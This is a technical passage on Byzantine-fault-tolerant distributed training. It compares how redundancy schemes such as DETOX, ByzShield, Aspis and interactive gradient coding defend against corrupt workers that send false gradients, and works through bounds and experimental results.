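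All of this assumes that adding examples to the mini-batch would still help. The *Garfield* experiments kept the total mini-batch at about 480 images because other studies had reported that larger ones didn't speed up convergence. Once larger mini-batches stop helping, a cluster loses little by using spare workers to compute duplicate gradients.

### Noise averages out, but bias need not

Over many steps, random errors partly cancel while a persistent bias adds up, as in the earlier example of an attack on the median. After T steps, exact recovery's noise totals about 0.087 × √T. The trimmed mean's bias in the bell-curve example totals 0.042 × T, which exceeds that noise after about four steps.

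The drift eventually stops, because the true gradient grows as the parameters move away from the best solution and pulls them back. Training settles where this pull balances the attack. Lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of noise, because each random error moves the parameters less and more errors cancel out before the parameters have moved far. A lower rate doesn't change the balance point, because it shrinks the attack and the pull by the same factor.

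Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, put this into one formula for any κ-robust rule. In its simplest form, and apart from constants, the average squared gradient over T steps is at most

Δ/(γT) + γσ²/h + κ(σ² + G²)

Here γ is the learning rate, Δ is how far the loss starts above its minimum, σ² is the variance of a worker's gradient and h is the number of honest workers. G² again measures how much the workers' data differ. A small learning rate and a long run can make the first two terms arbitrarily small, but the last term doesn't depend on γ or T. Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so a better analysis couldn't remove that term.

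Exact recovery has no such bias term because its server recovers the sum without error. At equal computation, however, its noise term is about r times as large. With r = 11, training that is limited by noise needs up to 11 times as many steps for the same result, but it can get as close to a solution as it would without corrupt workers. Some of the bias from robust aggregation appears even without an attack. *Garfield*'s robust systems lost up to 10% in final accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with plain averaging, although part of that loss came from using several servers whose models drifted apart.

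Worker momentum weakens this argument for redundancy. Ruan and colleagues show that momentum removes κσ² from the last term, and G² is zero if the server shuffles the data. The trimmed mean then has no lasting error either, and it doesn't have to use most of its computation on duplicate gradients.

But momentum offers this protection only while the same workers stay corrupt. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the corrupt workers changed at every step, which makes no difference to DRACO.

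## Voting in small groups before taking a median

Exact recovery needs 2s + 1 copies of every gradient because it has to work whichever s workers are corrupt. A trimmed mean needs only one copy, but corrupt workers can bias it. DETOX, by Rajput and colleagues, combines the two defences. The server takes a majority vote among a few copies of each gradient, which can outvote most of the corrupt workers, and then applies a statistical rule to limit the damage from the rest.

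### How DETOX works

Before training starts, the server divides the P workers at random into groups of r, where r is an odd number. The groups stay the same for the whole run. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The server splits the mini-batch into P/r parts and gives each group one part.
2. Every worker in a group computes the gradient on the group's part.
3. The server takes a majority vote in each group. If there is no majority, it uses zero.
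4. It sorts the P/r winning gradients at random into sets and averages each set.
5. It applies a robust rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, to these averages and updates the model with the result.

The first three steps are the repetition code with fewer copies. If most workers in a group are corrupt, the server loses that vote.

The fourth step resembles bucketing and has the same drawback, since one bad gradient spoils the average of its whole set. DETOX can tolerate this because few of the winning gradients are bad. Averaging reduces noise, which makes the median more accurate, and it leaves fewer vectors for the robust rule to process. Having fewer vectors helps most with Krum and Bulyan, whose computation grows with the square of the number of vectors.

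### Why a few extra copies go a long way

Suppose 10% of the workers in a large cluster are corrupt. The server loses the vote in a random group of three if at least two of its workers are corrupt, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. In a group of five it takes three corrupt workers, and the probability falls to 0.86%. For 10,000 workers, 1,000 of them corrupt, the averages are as follows:

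| Redundancy ratio (r) | Votes | Share lost | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 2.8% | 93 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.86% | 17 |
| 7 | 1,429 | 0.27% | 4 |
| 9 | 1,111 | 0.09% | 1 |

Nine copies leave about one bad vote. DRACO would need 2,001 copies to guarantee that there are none.

Rajput and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a share α of the workers is corrupt, the expected number of lost votes is at most

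(2s/r) × (40α(1 − α))^((r − 1)/2)

provided that r is at least 5, α is below 1/40 and there are at least two groups. The bound falls exponentially as r grows, while the number of votes falls only in proportion to 1/r.

If α is at most 1/80, the expression in brackets is at most 1/2, so every two extra copies halve it. This leads to their rule for choosing r. To push the expected number of lost votes down to one, it is enough that

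r ≥ 3 + 2 log₂ s

With 1,000 workers, 12 of them corrupt, voting in small groups before taking a median requires 11 copies of each gradient computation, whereas DRACO requires 25. With 10,000 workers, 125 of them corrupt, it requires 17 copies instead of 251.

A limit of one corrupt worker in 80 is very strict, but it comes from rough estimates in the proof, and Rajput and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the constants. If α is the fraction of workers that are corrupt, the true probability of losing a vote shrinks roughly like powers of 4α(1 − α), without the proof's extra factor of ten, and 4α(1 − α) is below 1 for any corrupt minority. They also tested far beyond the limit, simulating 220,000 workers, 9% of them corrupt, with 11 copies of each gradient. With randomly drawn groups, corrupt workers would win only three or four of the 20,000 votes on average. Voting first made both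 the geometric and the coordinate-wise median more accurate, and their errors depended less on the number of dimensions.

### What remains for the median

Once only a handful of bad votes remain, the error of the final median is of the order

σ × √(log(1/δ) / B)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single example's gradient and B is the size of the mini-batch. For the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, log(d/δ) replaces log(1/δ). Apart from the logarithm, this is the ordinary sampling error of B examples. The share of corrupt workers has dropped out of the formula, whereas the error of a plain median grows with α√(P/B).

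The constants again limit what this proves about real clusters. The theorem uses 128 × ln(1/δ) averages in the fourth step for the geometric median, or 128 × ln(d/δ) for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. For 99% confidence, the geometric median needs about 680 averages, and the coordinate-wise median needs about 2,750 for a network of 11 million parameters. Each average needs at least one group of workers, so the guarantee covers only clusters with thousands of machines. Rajput and colleagues used three or five averages in their experiments with the coordinate-wise median.

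### Forty-five workers, five of them corrupt

Those experiments had 45 workers in 15 groups of three, with five corrupt workers. The theorem does not cover this case, because 11% of workers being corrupt is well above its limit and it excludes groups of three. A separate result for r = 3 shows that the expected number of lost votes here is at most 0.70. Of the 14,190 possible groups of three, 410 contain at least two corrupt workers, so the exact average is 15 × 410 / 14,190 = 0.43 lost votes out of 15.

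About 60% of random draws put the five corrupt workers in five different groups, and the server then loses no votes. It loses one vote in 37% of draws and two in 3%. Because DETOX draws the groups only once, an unlucky draw affects every step of the run. Drawing new groups at each step would spread the unlucky draws evenly over all runs.

However, voting can slightly increase the corrupt share if the adversary knows the groups and chooses its workers accordingly. It takes two corrupt workers to win a group of three, so five can win two groups. Then 2 of 15 votes are corrupt (13%), compared with 5 of the original 45 gradients (11%).

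In general, an informed adversary can corrupt a share of up to

2r/(r + 1) × α

of the votes. With three copies this is 1.5 times the share of corrupt workers, and with many copies it is almost twice that share. Redundancy in fixed groups can therefore make the worst case worse, until r reaches 2s + 1 and the adversary can no longer win any vote.

At equal computation, the trimmed mean shows what voting first is worth. In the earlier comparison, with 32 examples per worker and five corrupt workers sending extremely low values, its bias was about 0.042 standard deviations of a single example's gradient. With groups of three, the same work covers 480 different examples instead of 1,440. Suppose the server drops the two highest and two lowest of the 15 winning gradients and averages the rest:

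| Method | Corrupt inputs to the trimmed mean | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean alone | 5 of 45 | 0.042 |
| Voting first, no vote lost | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Voting first, one vote lost | 1 of 15 | 0.019 |
| Voting first, two votes lost | 2 of 15 | 0.046 |

Voting first raises the random error from about 0.03 to about 0.05, since each step uses fewer examples. When the corrupt workers are placed at random, voting first is usually still better because it reduces bias, which matters more than random error over many steps. Against an informed adversary, voting first increases both.

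Whether an adversary can target particular groups depends on how workers become corrupt. Someone who contributes a few machines before the server draws the groups can't choose which groups they join. But DETOX keeps the same groups for the whole run, so an intruder who learns them could break into two machines in the same group. Redrawing the groups frequently would stop that intruder, but not one who can corrupt a new set of workers after every draw.

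### What the DETOX experiments showed

Rajput and colleagues tested DETOX against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which hides within the normal spread of honest gradients. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and VGG-13 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. These are the accuracies on unseen images:

| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, after voting | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, after voting |
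|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.21% | 8.64% | 59.51% |
| Multi-Krum | 45.24% | 80.3% | 17.18% | 42.98% |
| Bulyan | 42.56% | 76.8% | 11.06% | 46.82% |

Staying within that spread doesn't help an attacker in a vote among copies of the same gradient, because even a slightly false gradient differs from the honest copies. The gains are large for every aggregation rule, but three features of the tests make it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the vote itself.

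First, DETOX workers did three times as much computation, processing 96 images each per step compared with 32 for the plain rules. This also made the gradients in the vote less noisy. The natural comparison would have been a plain median with 96 images per worker, which would also have made the attack harder to hide.

Second, the plain rules used much smaller learning rates. Rajput and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method, and the median's initial rate was about 0.1 with DETOX, 51 times the rate of about 0.002 it had on its own. The attack may have made larger steps unusable. But a model also learns less with such small steps in a run of limited length, so part of the gap probably reflects slow training.

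Third, the corrupt workers were placed at random. More than half of such placements produce no corrupt votes, so the attack can't affect the model. Two corrupt votes would have put the median at risk, because the server in these runs took it over only three averages, each of five winning gradients. Two corrupt votes fall into different averages 71% of the time, and two corrupt averages out of three control the median.

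The vote also helped signSGD, a method in which workers send only the sign of each gradient entry and the server takes the majority sign. When the corrupt workers sent −1 for every entry, adding the group vote raised accuracy from 34.92% to 78.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.12% to 40.37% on CIFAR-100. All the robust rules did well against the cruder reversed-gradient attack, even without the vote.

DETOX was also up to three times faster per step. With the coordinate-wise median, it reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 five times as fast under the reversed-gradient attack. These runs used ordinary processors, and the server spent much of each step on the robust rules, so redundancy could save time here despite the earlier finding that it rarely does. On graphics cards, where *Garfield* computed a median in milliseconds, DETOX would have little server time to save. Communication also became faster,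 although the workers sent the same number of vectors. Rajput and colleagues explain that the extra computation made the workers finish at more varied times, so fewer of them competed for the network at once.

### Spreading the copies

An informed adversary is effective against fixed groups because two workers who share one part of the mini-batch share all their parts. ByzShield, by Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, keeps the same number of copies of each part but assigns them so that any two workers share at most one part.

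Their example has 15 workers, 25 parts and three copies of each part. The parts are numbered from left to right in a grid of five rows and five columns. The assignment comes from Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. If rows and columns count from 0, the cell in row i and column j of the three squares contains the remainder of i + j, 2i + j and 3i + j after division by 5. Each symbol in each square corresponds to one worker, who gets the five parts in the cells with that symbol:

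| Workers | First square | Second square | Third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 11 | 1, 10, 14, 18, 22 | 1, 9, 12, 20, 23 | 1, 8, 15, 17, 24 |
| 2, 7, 12 | 2, 6, 15, 19, 23 | 2, 10, 13, 16, 24 | 2, 9, 11, 18, 25 |
| 3, 8, 13 | 3, 7, 11, 20, 24 | 3, 6, 14, 17, 25 | 3, 10, 12, 19, 21 |
| 4, 9, 14 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 25 | 4, 7, 15, 18, 21 | 4, 6, 13, 20, 22 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 | 5, 8, 11, 19, 22 | 5, 7, 14, 16, 23 |

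Two workers share exactly one part if they are from different squares and none if they are from the same square, because each part goes to only one worker per square. Workers 1 and 6, for example, share only part 1. If both are corrupt, they win the vote on that part and corrupt 1 of 25 gradients, or 4%. In fixed groups of three, two corrupt workers can win one vote out of five, or 20%.

If worker 12 is also corrupt, the corrupt workers win the votes on two more parts, because worker 12 shares part 18 with worker 1 and part 9 with worker 6. Together, the three workers win the votes on parts 1, 9 and 18. The server then takes the coordinate-wise median of the 25 winning gradients.

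### The bound on corrupted gradients

The guarantee comes from counting copies. If each worker has l parts, the s corrupt workers hold sl copies in total. Suppose these cover N different parts, and the corrupt workers win c votes. Each part they win uses up at least (r + 1)/2 of their copies, and each of the other N − c parts uses up at least one. Therefore

sl ≥ c(r + 1)/2 + (N − c), which gives c ≤ 2(sl − N)/(r − 1)

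The more different parts the corrupt workers hold, the fewer votes they can win. The server therefore wants an assignment in which every small set of workers covers many different parts. Mathematicians call a network with this property an expander graph. For the Latin-square assignment, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy show that

N ≥ sl / (1 + (r − 1)s/P)

With five corrupt workers in the example, N is at least 25 / (1 + 2 × 5/15) = 15, so they can win at most 10 votes. By going through every possible choice of five workers, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy found that the true maximum is 8. Putting the two inequalities together limits the share of corrupted gradients to

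2rα² / (1 + (r − 1)α)

When the fraction α of corrupt workers is small, the maximum share of group votes they can corrupt is proportional to α² in ByzShield and to α in fixed groups. With three copies of each gradient computation and 10% of the workers corrupt, the maximum is 5% for ByzShield and 15% for fixed groups.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's bound is looser with more copies, though they call it very accurate. For 25 workers and five copies, they use Ramanujan graphs, which are expanders with the best possible spread by the usual measure. With five corrupt workers, the bound is 5.56 gradients, but the true maximum is 2.

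Spreading the copies stops helping when too many workers are corrupt. With six of 15 workers corrupt, an informed adversary corrupts 48% of the gradients under ByzShield and only 40% without redundancy. (For a cluster of 35 workers, the ByzShield paper's figures without redundancy are for 25 workers by mistake. With the right number, 13 corrupt workers corrupt 37% of the gradients without redundancy and 41% under ByzShield, so redundancy has stopped helping there too.)

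### ByzShield in training

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each gradient. For each method they tested, they chose the corrupt workers that would do the most damage. With three or five corrupt workers using the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, ByzShield was at least 20% more accurate on average than the plain median or DETOX with a median of averages.

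DETOX sometimes did worse than having no redundancy. Three corrupt workers could control one of its five votes (20%), but only 3 of the 25 gradients without redundancy (12%), and the plain median was more accurate under the reversed-gradient attack. Nine corrupt workers controlled three of the five votes, and accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. In that test, the model still learned with ByzShield, which had 36% of its gradients corrupted, but ByzShield did worse than plain Multi-Krum.

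Full training with three corrupt workers took longer with DETOX (4 hours) and ByzShield (10.81 hours) than with the plain median (3.14 hours). DETOX and ByzShield do the same amount of gradient computation, but a DETOX worker sends only one vector per step. A ByzShield worker has to send a separate gradient for each of its five parts, because it shares each part with a different set of workers and the server has to vote on each part separately. ByzShield's server also has to count more votes and compute a median of 25 vectors.

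### Finding the workers who agree

ByzShield votes on each part separately and then discards the record of which worker voted for what. But each disagreement is also evidence about which workers are corrupt. *Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) uses this evidence to look for them, and *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) develops the method further.

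Aspis creates one part of the mini-batch for every possible set of r workers. With 15 workers and three copies there are 455 such sets, so the server splits the mini-batch into 455 parts. Each worker computes 91 of them and shares 13 with any given colleague. The server then works as follows:

1. It compares the answers of each pair of workers on all the parts they share, and links the two workers if they agree on every one.
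2. It looks for the largest clique, a set of workers who are all linked to each other. The honest workers always agree, so they form a clique of at least P − s.
3. If there is only one largest clique, the server trusts its members and ignores everyone else. For each part it uses an answer from a trusted worker, and it averages the results.
4. If there are several largest cliques, it can't tell which one is honest. It then takes a majority vote on each part and a median of the winning gradients.

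Corrupt workers who act independently and falsify everything are easy to catch, because each of them disagrees with every honest worker. If six of 15 workers do this, the server identifies all six. Only 20 parts, about 4%, were assigned to three corrupt workers each, and the server leaves those gradients out of the average instead of including false ones.

Finding the largest clique can be extremely slow in general, but it is fast for these networks. With 100 workers, the server took about 4 seconds to build the network of links and about 0.05 seconds to find the cliques.

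### How corrupt workers can hide

Colluding workers can avoid detection by limiting which honest workers they contradict. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 out of seven are corrupt. They choose three honest workers, say 4, 5 and 6, and send false gradients only for parts where they have a majority and any honest worker is one of those three. They always send correct gradients for parts they share with worker 7.

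The server then finds two cliques of four: workers 1, 2, 3 and 7, and workers 4, 5, 6 and 7. It would find the same two cliques whichever one was honest, which is also why 2s copies were not enough for exact recovery. The server therefore has to fall back on votes and a median.

But the need to hide limits the damage. The corrupt workers can lie only on parts that belong entirely to the six workers in the two opposing camps. There are 20 such sets of three, and the corrupt camp has the majority in half of them, so 10 of the 35 gradients are corrupt. Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that no strategy does better. With s corrupt workers, the maximum is

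½ × C(2s, r)

where C(2s, r) is the number of ways to choose r workers out of 2s.

This table shows the largest share of gradients that an informed adversary can corrupt with 15 workers. The last three columns use three copies:

| Corrupt workers | No redundancy | Fixed groups | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
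| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40.0% |

Aspis is better than the other methods throughout, for two separate reasons. First, every set of three workers has its own part, so all choices of corrupt workers are equivalent, and knowing the assignment does not help the adversary choose them. Three corrupt workers out of 15 have a majority on 37 of the 455 parts, or 8.1%, which is exactly the average for randomly drawn groups. Second, the threat of detection keeps them from lying on 27 of those parts, which leaves 10, or 2.2% of all parts.

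Under Aspis, an informed adversary who controls a fraction α of the workers in a large cluster can corrupt about 4α³ of the group votes when each gradient is computed three times. With 10% of the workers corrupt, that is 0.4%, compared with a limit of 5% for ByzShield and 15% for fixed groups.

### The cost of so many parts

All three methods compute each gradient three times, but they differ in how much the workers send. A ResNet-18 gradient takes about 45 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. With 15 workers, each Aspis worker sends 91 gradients per step, or about 4 gigabytes, and the server receives about 60 gigabytes. With 100 workers, there would be 161,700 parts, and each worker would send 4,851 gradients. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis for fairly compact models, and report that training with it took up to five times as long as with other methods.

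The mini-batch also has to contain at least one example for every part, and preferably many more. In the tests with 15 workers and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, Aspis used mini-batches of 14,560 images, while the plain rules and DETOX used 480. Every method went through the 50,000 training images 16 times, so Aspis updated the model about 55 times, while the others updated it about 1,670 times.

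Under that attack, Aspis was at least 35% more accurate on average than the plain median and DETOX, with two or four corrupt workers. Its results hardly changed between two random seeds, whereas those of the other methods varied considerably. The batch size differed as well as the defence, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the defence. A small bias has fewer chances to add up over 55 updates than over 1,670, although the model also has fewer updates in which to learn.

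The large mini-batches seem to have hurt Aspis against weaker attacks. It did less well under the reversed-gradient attack, even though fewer of its gradients were corrupt, and Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute this to the batch size. Most methods reached about 80% accuracy in those tests, but DETOX failed with four corrupt workers, who controlled two of its five votes.

Konstantinidis and colleagues also tested linear regression, using the geometric median as the robust rule. When six of the 15 workers were corrupt and sent reversed gradients, Aspis converged within 30 steps, while DETOX diverged in all 100 simulations. This is expected, because the corrupt workers had won three of DETOX's five votes, and no median is reliable when most of its inputs are corrupt. But when the corrupt workers sent a constant vector, the plain geometric median converged faster than Aspis.

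The convergence proof for Aspis suggests another drawback of using many parts. The proof covers strongly convex losses when each step uses all n training examples, and it bounds the remaining error at the order of √(df/n), where f is the number of parts. The bound grows with √f because splitting the data into more parts makes each gradient noisier. Going from 15 parts to 455 multiplies the bound by about 5.5, though the actual error may grow less.

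### Catching corrupt workers over several steps

To avoid huge mini-batches, Konstantinidis and colleagues designed a variant called Aspis+. It uses a block design, an arrangement in which every two workers share the same small number of parts. Here is one for seven workers and seven parts, with the three workers who compute each part:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
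| Workers | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 5, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 5, 7 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 6, 7 |

Every pair of workers shares exactly one part. A similar design for 15 workers has 35 parts instead of the 455 that Aspis needs, so each worker sends seven gradients per step instead of 91.

With so few shared parts, one step gives the server little evidence. The server therefore randomly reassigns the workers to the design in every step and records all disagreements over several steps. An honest worker can disagree with at most s others, so the server flags any worker that has disagreed with more than s.

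Suppose workers 1 and 2 are corrupt and return false answers whenever they share a part. In the first step they contradict worker 3. If the next two assignments pair them with worker 7 and then worker 5, each has disagreed with three honest workers after three steps. The limit is two, so the server flags both. From then on it ignores their answers and takes a vote and a median over what remains.

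This works only if the same workers stay corrupt for a while. In the experiments, Konstantinidis and colleagues drew a new random set of corrupt workers every 50 steps, and the server cleared its record of disagreements every 15 steps. The server found all the corrupt workers within about five steps. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, with two of 15 workers corrupt, Aspis+ was at least 15% more accurate than the alternatives. With seven of 25 workers corrupt and sending a constant vector, it was at least 20% more accurate than defences based on signSGD.

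The corrupt workers in these tests sent false gradients for every part where they had a majority, which is why the server found them quickly. Corrupt workers could instead use the strategy that works against Aspis, sending false gradients only when the third worker belongs to a fixed set of s honest workers. None of them would then exceed the limit, however long the server kept its records. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis+ mainly for clusters whose failures aren't deliberate, and leave its worst case open.

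## Recomputing only when answers disagree

The voting schemes compute every copy in advance, at every step, even when all the workers answer correctly. A server can save much of this work by requesting just enough copies to detect an error, and requesting more only when the copies disagree.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

If s + 1 workers compute the same gradient, at least one of them is honest. When all s + 1 copies agree, they match the honest one, so they must be correct. When they disagree, the server has detected an error, but correcting it still takes 2s + 1 copies. With five corrupt workers, detection takes six copies and correction takes 11.

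Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, built a training scheme on this difference:

1. The server gives each gradient to s + 1 workers.
2. If all copies of a gradient agree, the server uses it.
3. If they disagree, the server gives that gradient to s more workers and takes a majority vote among all 2s + 1 copies.
4. The server expels every worker who lost the vote and lowers s accordingly.

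Every dispute exposes at least one corrupt worker, so at most s steps in the whole run can have a dispute. Over thousands of steps, each gradient is therefore computed s + 1 times or fewer on average, about half as many as with DRACO.

The scheme also works with coded messages. In Tandon and colleagues' three-worker example, worker 3 sent 20 instead of 8, and the server could detect that a message was false but not who had sent it. The server can now have each worker compute the one gradient it lacks and report what the other two should have sent. Workers 1 and 2 both report 8 for worker 3's message, which outvotes the 20.

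Expelling workers only helps if the same ones stay corrupt, as Gupta and Vaidya assume. Unlike DRACO, their scheme is vulnerable to an adversary who can corrupt a new set of workers at every step, because the adversary could cause a dispute every time and the server would gradually expel its whole cluster.

The other drawback is that the server still has s + 1 workers compute each gradient even if the corrupt workers never send anything false. No scheme that guarantees a correct result at every step can use fewer copies, because if only s workers compute a gradient, all of them may be corrupt and agree on the same false value.

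### Checking only some steps

To reduce computation further, Gupta and Vaidya let the server skip most of the checks. By default, one worker computes each gradient, as in ordinary training. After the gradients arrive, the server checks that step with probability q. If it does, it has s more workers recompute each gradient and handles any disagreement as before. The workers send their gradients before they know whether a check will follow.

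A step without a check uses one copy of each gradient, and a step with a check uses at most 2s + 1. The expected number of copies is therefore at most

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (2s + 1) = 1 + 2sq

Few checks can end in a dispute, so the long-run number of copies is closer to 1 + sq, or 1.5 with five corrupt workers and a check every tenth step.

Gupta and Vaidya measure the overhead as an efficiency, the number of gradients used divided by the number computed. They average this ratio over the steps and get at least 1 − 2sq/(2s + 1), which is 91% in the example. This average understates the redundant work. If nine steps use one copy and the tenth uses 11, the workers compute 20 gradients for every 10 that the server uses, so half the work is redundant.

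The price of skipping checks is that some false gradients get through. The server checks each false gradient with probability q, so a corrupt worker can send 1/q of them on average before it is caught. The last one arrives in a checked step, where the server can correct it. That leaves (1 − q)/q false gradients per corrupt worker, whether the worker lies at every step or only occasionally. For five corrupt workers:

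| Chance of a check (q) | Copies of each gradient, without disputes | False gradients accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | up to 45 |
| 1% | 1.05 | up to 495 |

These false gradients can be arbitrarily large, so a single unchecked step can move the parameters any distance. Gupta and Vaidya argue that training converges from any starting point, so it will recover once the corrupt workers are gone or stop sending false gradients. Their guarantee of "exact fault-tolerance" therefore applies to where training eventually converges, not to each step along the way.

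However, real training runs end, so a corrupt worker could send correct gradients until the last step and then send −900. If the server checks 10% of steps, this attack has a 90% chance of ruining the final model. The server could prevent this by always checking the last steps or by keeping an earlier copy of the model.

Gupta and Vaidya also propose adjusting q during training. Their formula balances the extra computation needed for checking against the risk of a false update, and gives the risk more weight when the loss is high. Suppose five corrupt workers each send false gradients in 10% of steps. Then q is about 65% at a loss of 2.3, which is typical of a ten-class model whose accuracy is no better than chance, and about 2% at a loss of 0.1. The server would check least towards the end of training, when there is the least time to recover. It would also need to know how often the corrupt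 workers send false gradients.

Two of their other suggestions are more promising. The server could combine random checks with a light robust aggregation rule, which would limit the damage from unchecked steps. It could also recompute the gradients itself instead of asking more workers, although doing this for a whole disputed step would be a lot of work for one machine.

### Leading two workers to one disputed gradient

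The server can settle a dispute with much less work if it first finds exactly where two workers disagree. Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (2023), and their longer 2024 paper explains it with a game.

Alice, Bob and Carol agree on eight numbers and put each one in an envelope. Two of them are liars, and Dan doesn't know which two. He wants the sum of the numbers, and may ask questions and open envelopes, but wants to open as few as possible. Suppose they make these claims:

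| Player | First number | Second number | Other six numbers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 3 | 4 each | 28 |
| Bob | 2 | 7 | 4 each | 33 |
| Carol | 2 | 3 | 4 each | 29 |

Any of the three could be the honest one. A majority vote on each number would give Carol's answer, but if Alice is honest, Bob and Carol have simply agreed to lie about the first number. Dan can find the truth as follows:

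1. He asks all three players for the sum of all eight numbers and the sum of the first four. For the first four, Alice says 12, Bob 17 and Carol 13.
2. He picks Alice and Bob, whose totals differ. They disagree about the first four numbers, so he asks both for the sum of the first two. Alice says 4 and Bob says 9.
3. He asks both for the first number. Alice says 1 and Bob says 2, so he opens that envelope. It contains 2, so Alice is a liar.
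4. He compares Bob with Carol. Carol says that the first two numbers add up to 5 and that the first is 2. Bob has already said 9 and 2, so they must disagree about the second number.
5. He opens the second envelope and finds 3. Bob is the other liar, and Carol's sum of 29 is correct.

Dan has opened two envelopes and asked 12 questions. Hofmeister and colleagues count 14 questions in the worst case, where the second dispute is about the other half of the numbers. Asking everyone for every number would take 24. Changing their answers along the way doesn't help the liars, because two players who give different totals must also disagree about at least one of the two halves, and this remains true after every split.

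In training, the numbers are gradients, the players are the workers in a group, and opening an envelope is a local computation, in which the server computes one gradient itself. Gradients are long vectors, but the server only needs to follow one entry where the two workers' sums differ. At each split, one worker sends one number and the other accepts or rejects it with one bit.

The search therefore adds very little traffic. Hofmeister and colleagues give an example with ten corrupt workers, 10,000 gradients per worker and a million 16-bit entries in each gradient. DRACO would need 21 workers to send 2 megabytes each, while the new scheme needs 11, which reduces the traffic by 48%. The messages for settling disputes add about 300 bytes in total. The server computes at most ten gradients, while each worker computes 10,000.

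But the server has to ask the questions one after another. By the formula in the longer paper, this example could take up to 290 rounds of messages in a single step. If each round takes 50 milliseconds, as it might over the internet, the workers could wait about 15 seconds. The scheme guarantees exact recovery at every step, even if different workers are corrupt each time. If the same workers stay corrupt, the server can expel those it catches, which makes long searches rare.

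### More copies, fewer local computations

With s + 1 copies, the server may have to compute s gradients itself. Adding a few more copies reduces that number quickly. Suppose a fourth player, Frank, joins the game and is honest like Carol, while Alice and Bob still lie. Dan now knows that every true number has at least two supporters. If Alice alone makes a false claim, he can dismiss it without opening an envelope. Alice and Bob therefore have to tell the same lie, and Dan can expose them both by opening one envelope.

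In general, s + u copies guarantee at least u honest copies of each gradient. Corrupt workers must lie in teams of at least u to be taken seriously, and each local computation exposes a whole team. The server therefore has to compute at most s/u gradients, rounded down. These are the figures for five corrupt workers:

| Copies of each gradient | Guaranteed honest copies (u) | Local computations, at most |
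|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 6 | 0 |

Adding a seventh copy saves three local computations, but adding a ninth or tenth saves none. With 11 copies, the scheme is the same as DRACO's repetition code.

Hofmeister and colleagues proved that no scheme with this group assignment can do better in the worst case. The corrupt workers split into teams of u, and each team lies about a different gradient. If the server leaves one of these gradients unchecked, it can't tell whether the u workers on one side of the disagreement or the s workers on the other are lying. Alice and Bob's claims in the three-player game are an example of this attack, with teams of one.

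Slow workers reduce the benefit, because a copy that never arrives can't confirm another worker's answer. With eight copies and one slow worker, the maximum number of local computations rises from one to two.

Local computations settle disputes with little extra work, but the server still needs s + 1 copies to detect a dispute. If gradient computation takes 90% of an unprotected step, six copies make the step 5.5 times as long, compared with 10 times for 11 copies.

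### Assignments without groups

The search compares two workers that should have sent the same sum. With a cyclic assignment, every worker computes a different set of gradients, so even honest workers send different messages. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem by comparing the sums that the server decodes from different sets of workers.

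Their example uses the same code as Tandon and colleagues' three workers, so the earlier numbers fit. The three gradients are 2, 3 and 7, and worker 3 again sends 20 instead of 8. Workers 1 and 3 together give a sum of 24, while workers 2 and 3 give 36. The server then asks each worker for only the part of its message that comes from the first two gradients:

- Worker 1 sends 4 and worker 2 sends 3, both correct. Worker 3 should send 1 but sends 13.
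- From workers 1 and 3, the server gets 4 + 13 = 17 for the first two gradients. From workers 2 and 3, it gets 3 + 2 × 13 = 29.
- The server asks for the part that comes from the second gradient alone. Both pairs give 3, so they must disagree about the first gradient, with values of 14 and 26.
- In the second pair, only worker 3 computes the first gradient, so the 26 is worker 3's claim. The server computes this gradient itself, gets 2, and drops worker 3.

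Workers 1 and 2 then give the correct sum of 12. With more workers, the server compares s + 1 sets that differ in only one member each. Jain and colleagues proved that s sets wouldn't be enough, because the corrupt workers could make all of them give the same wrong sum.

The method works for any assignment that gives every gradient the same number of copies, but it benefits less from extra copies than group assignment does. With s corrupt workers and s + u copies of each gradient, it may take s + 1 − u local computations. For five corrupt workers, that is four computations with seven copies and three with eight, while group assignment needs only two and one, respectively. Jain and colleagues left open whether this could be improved.

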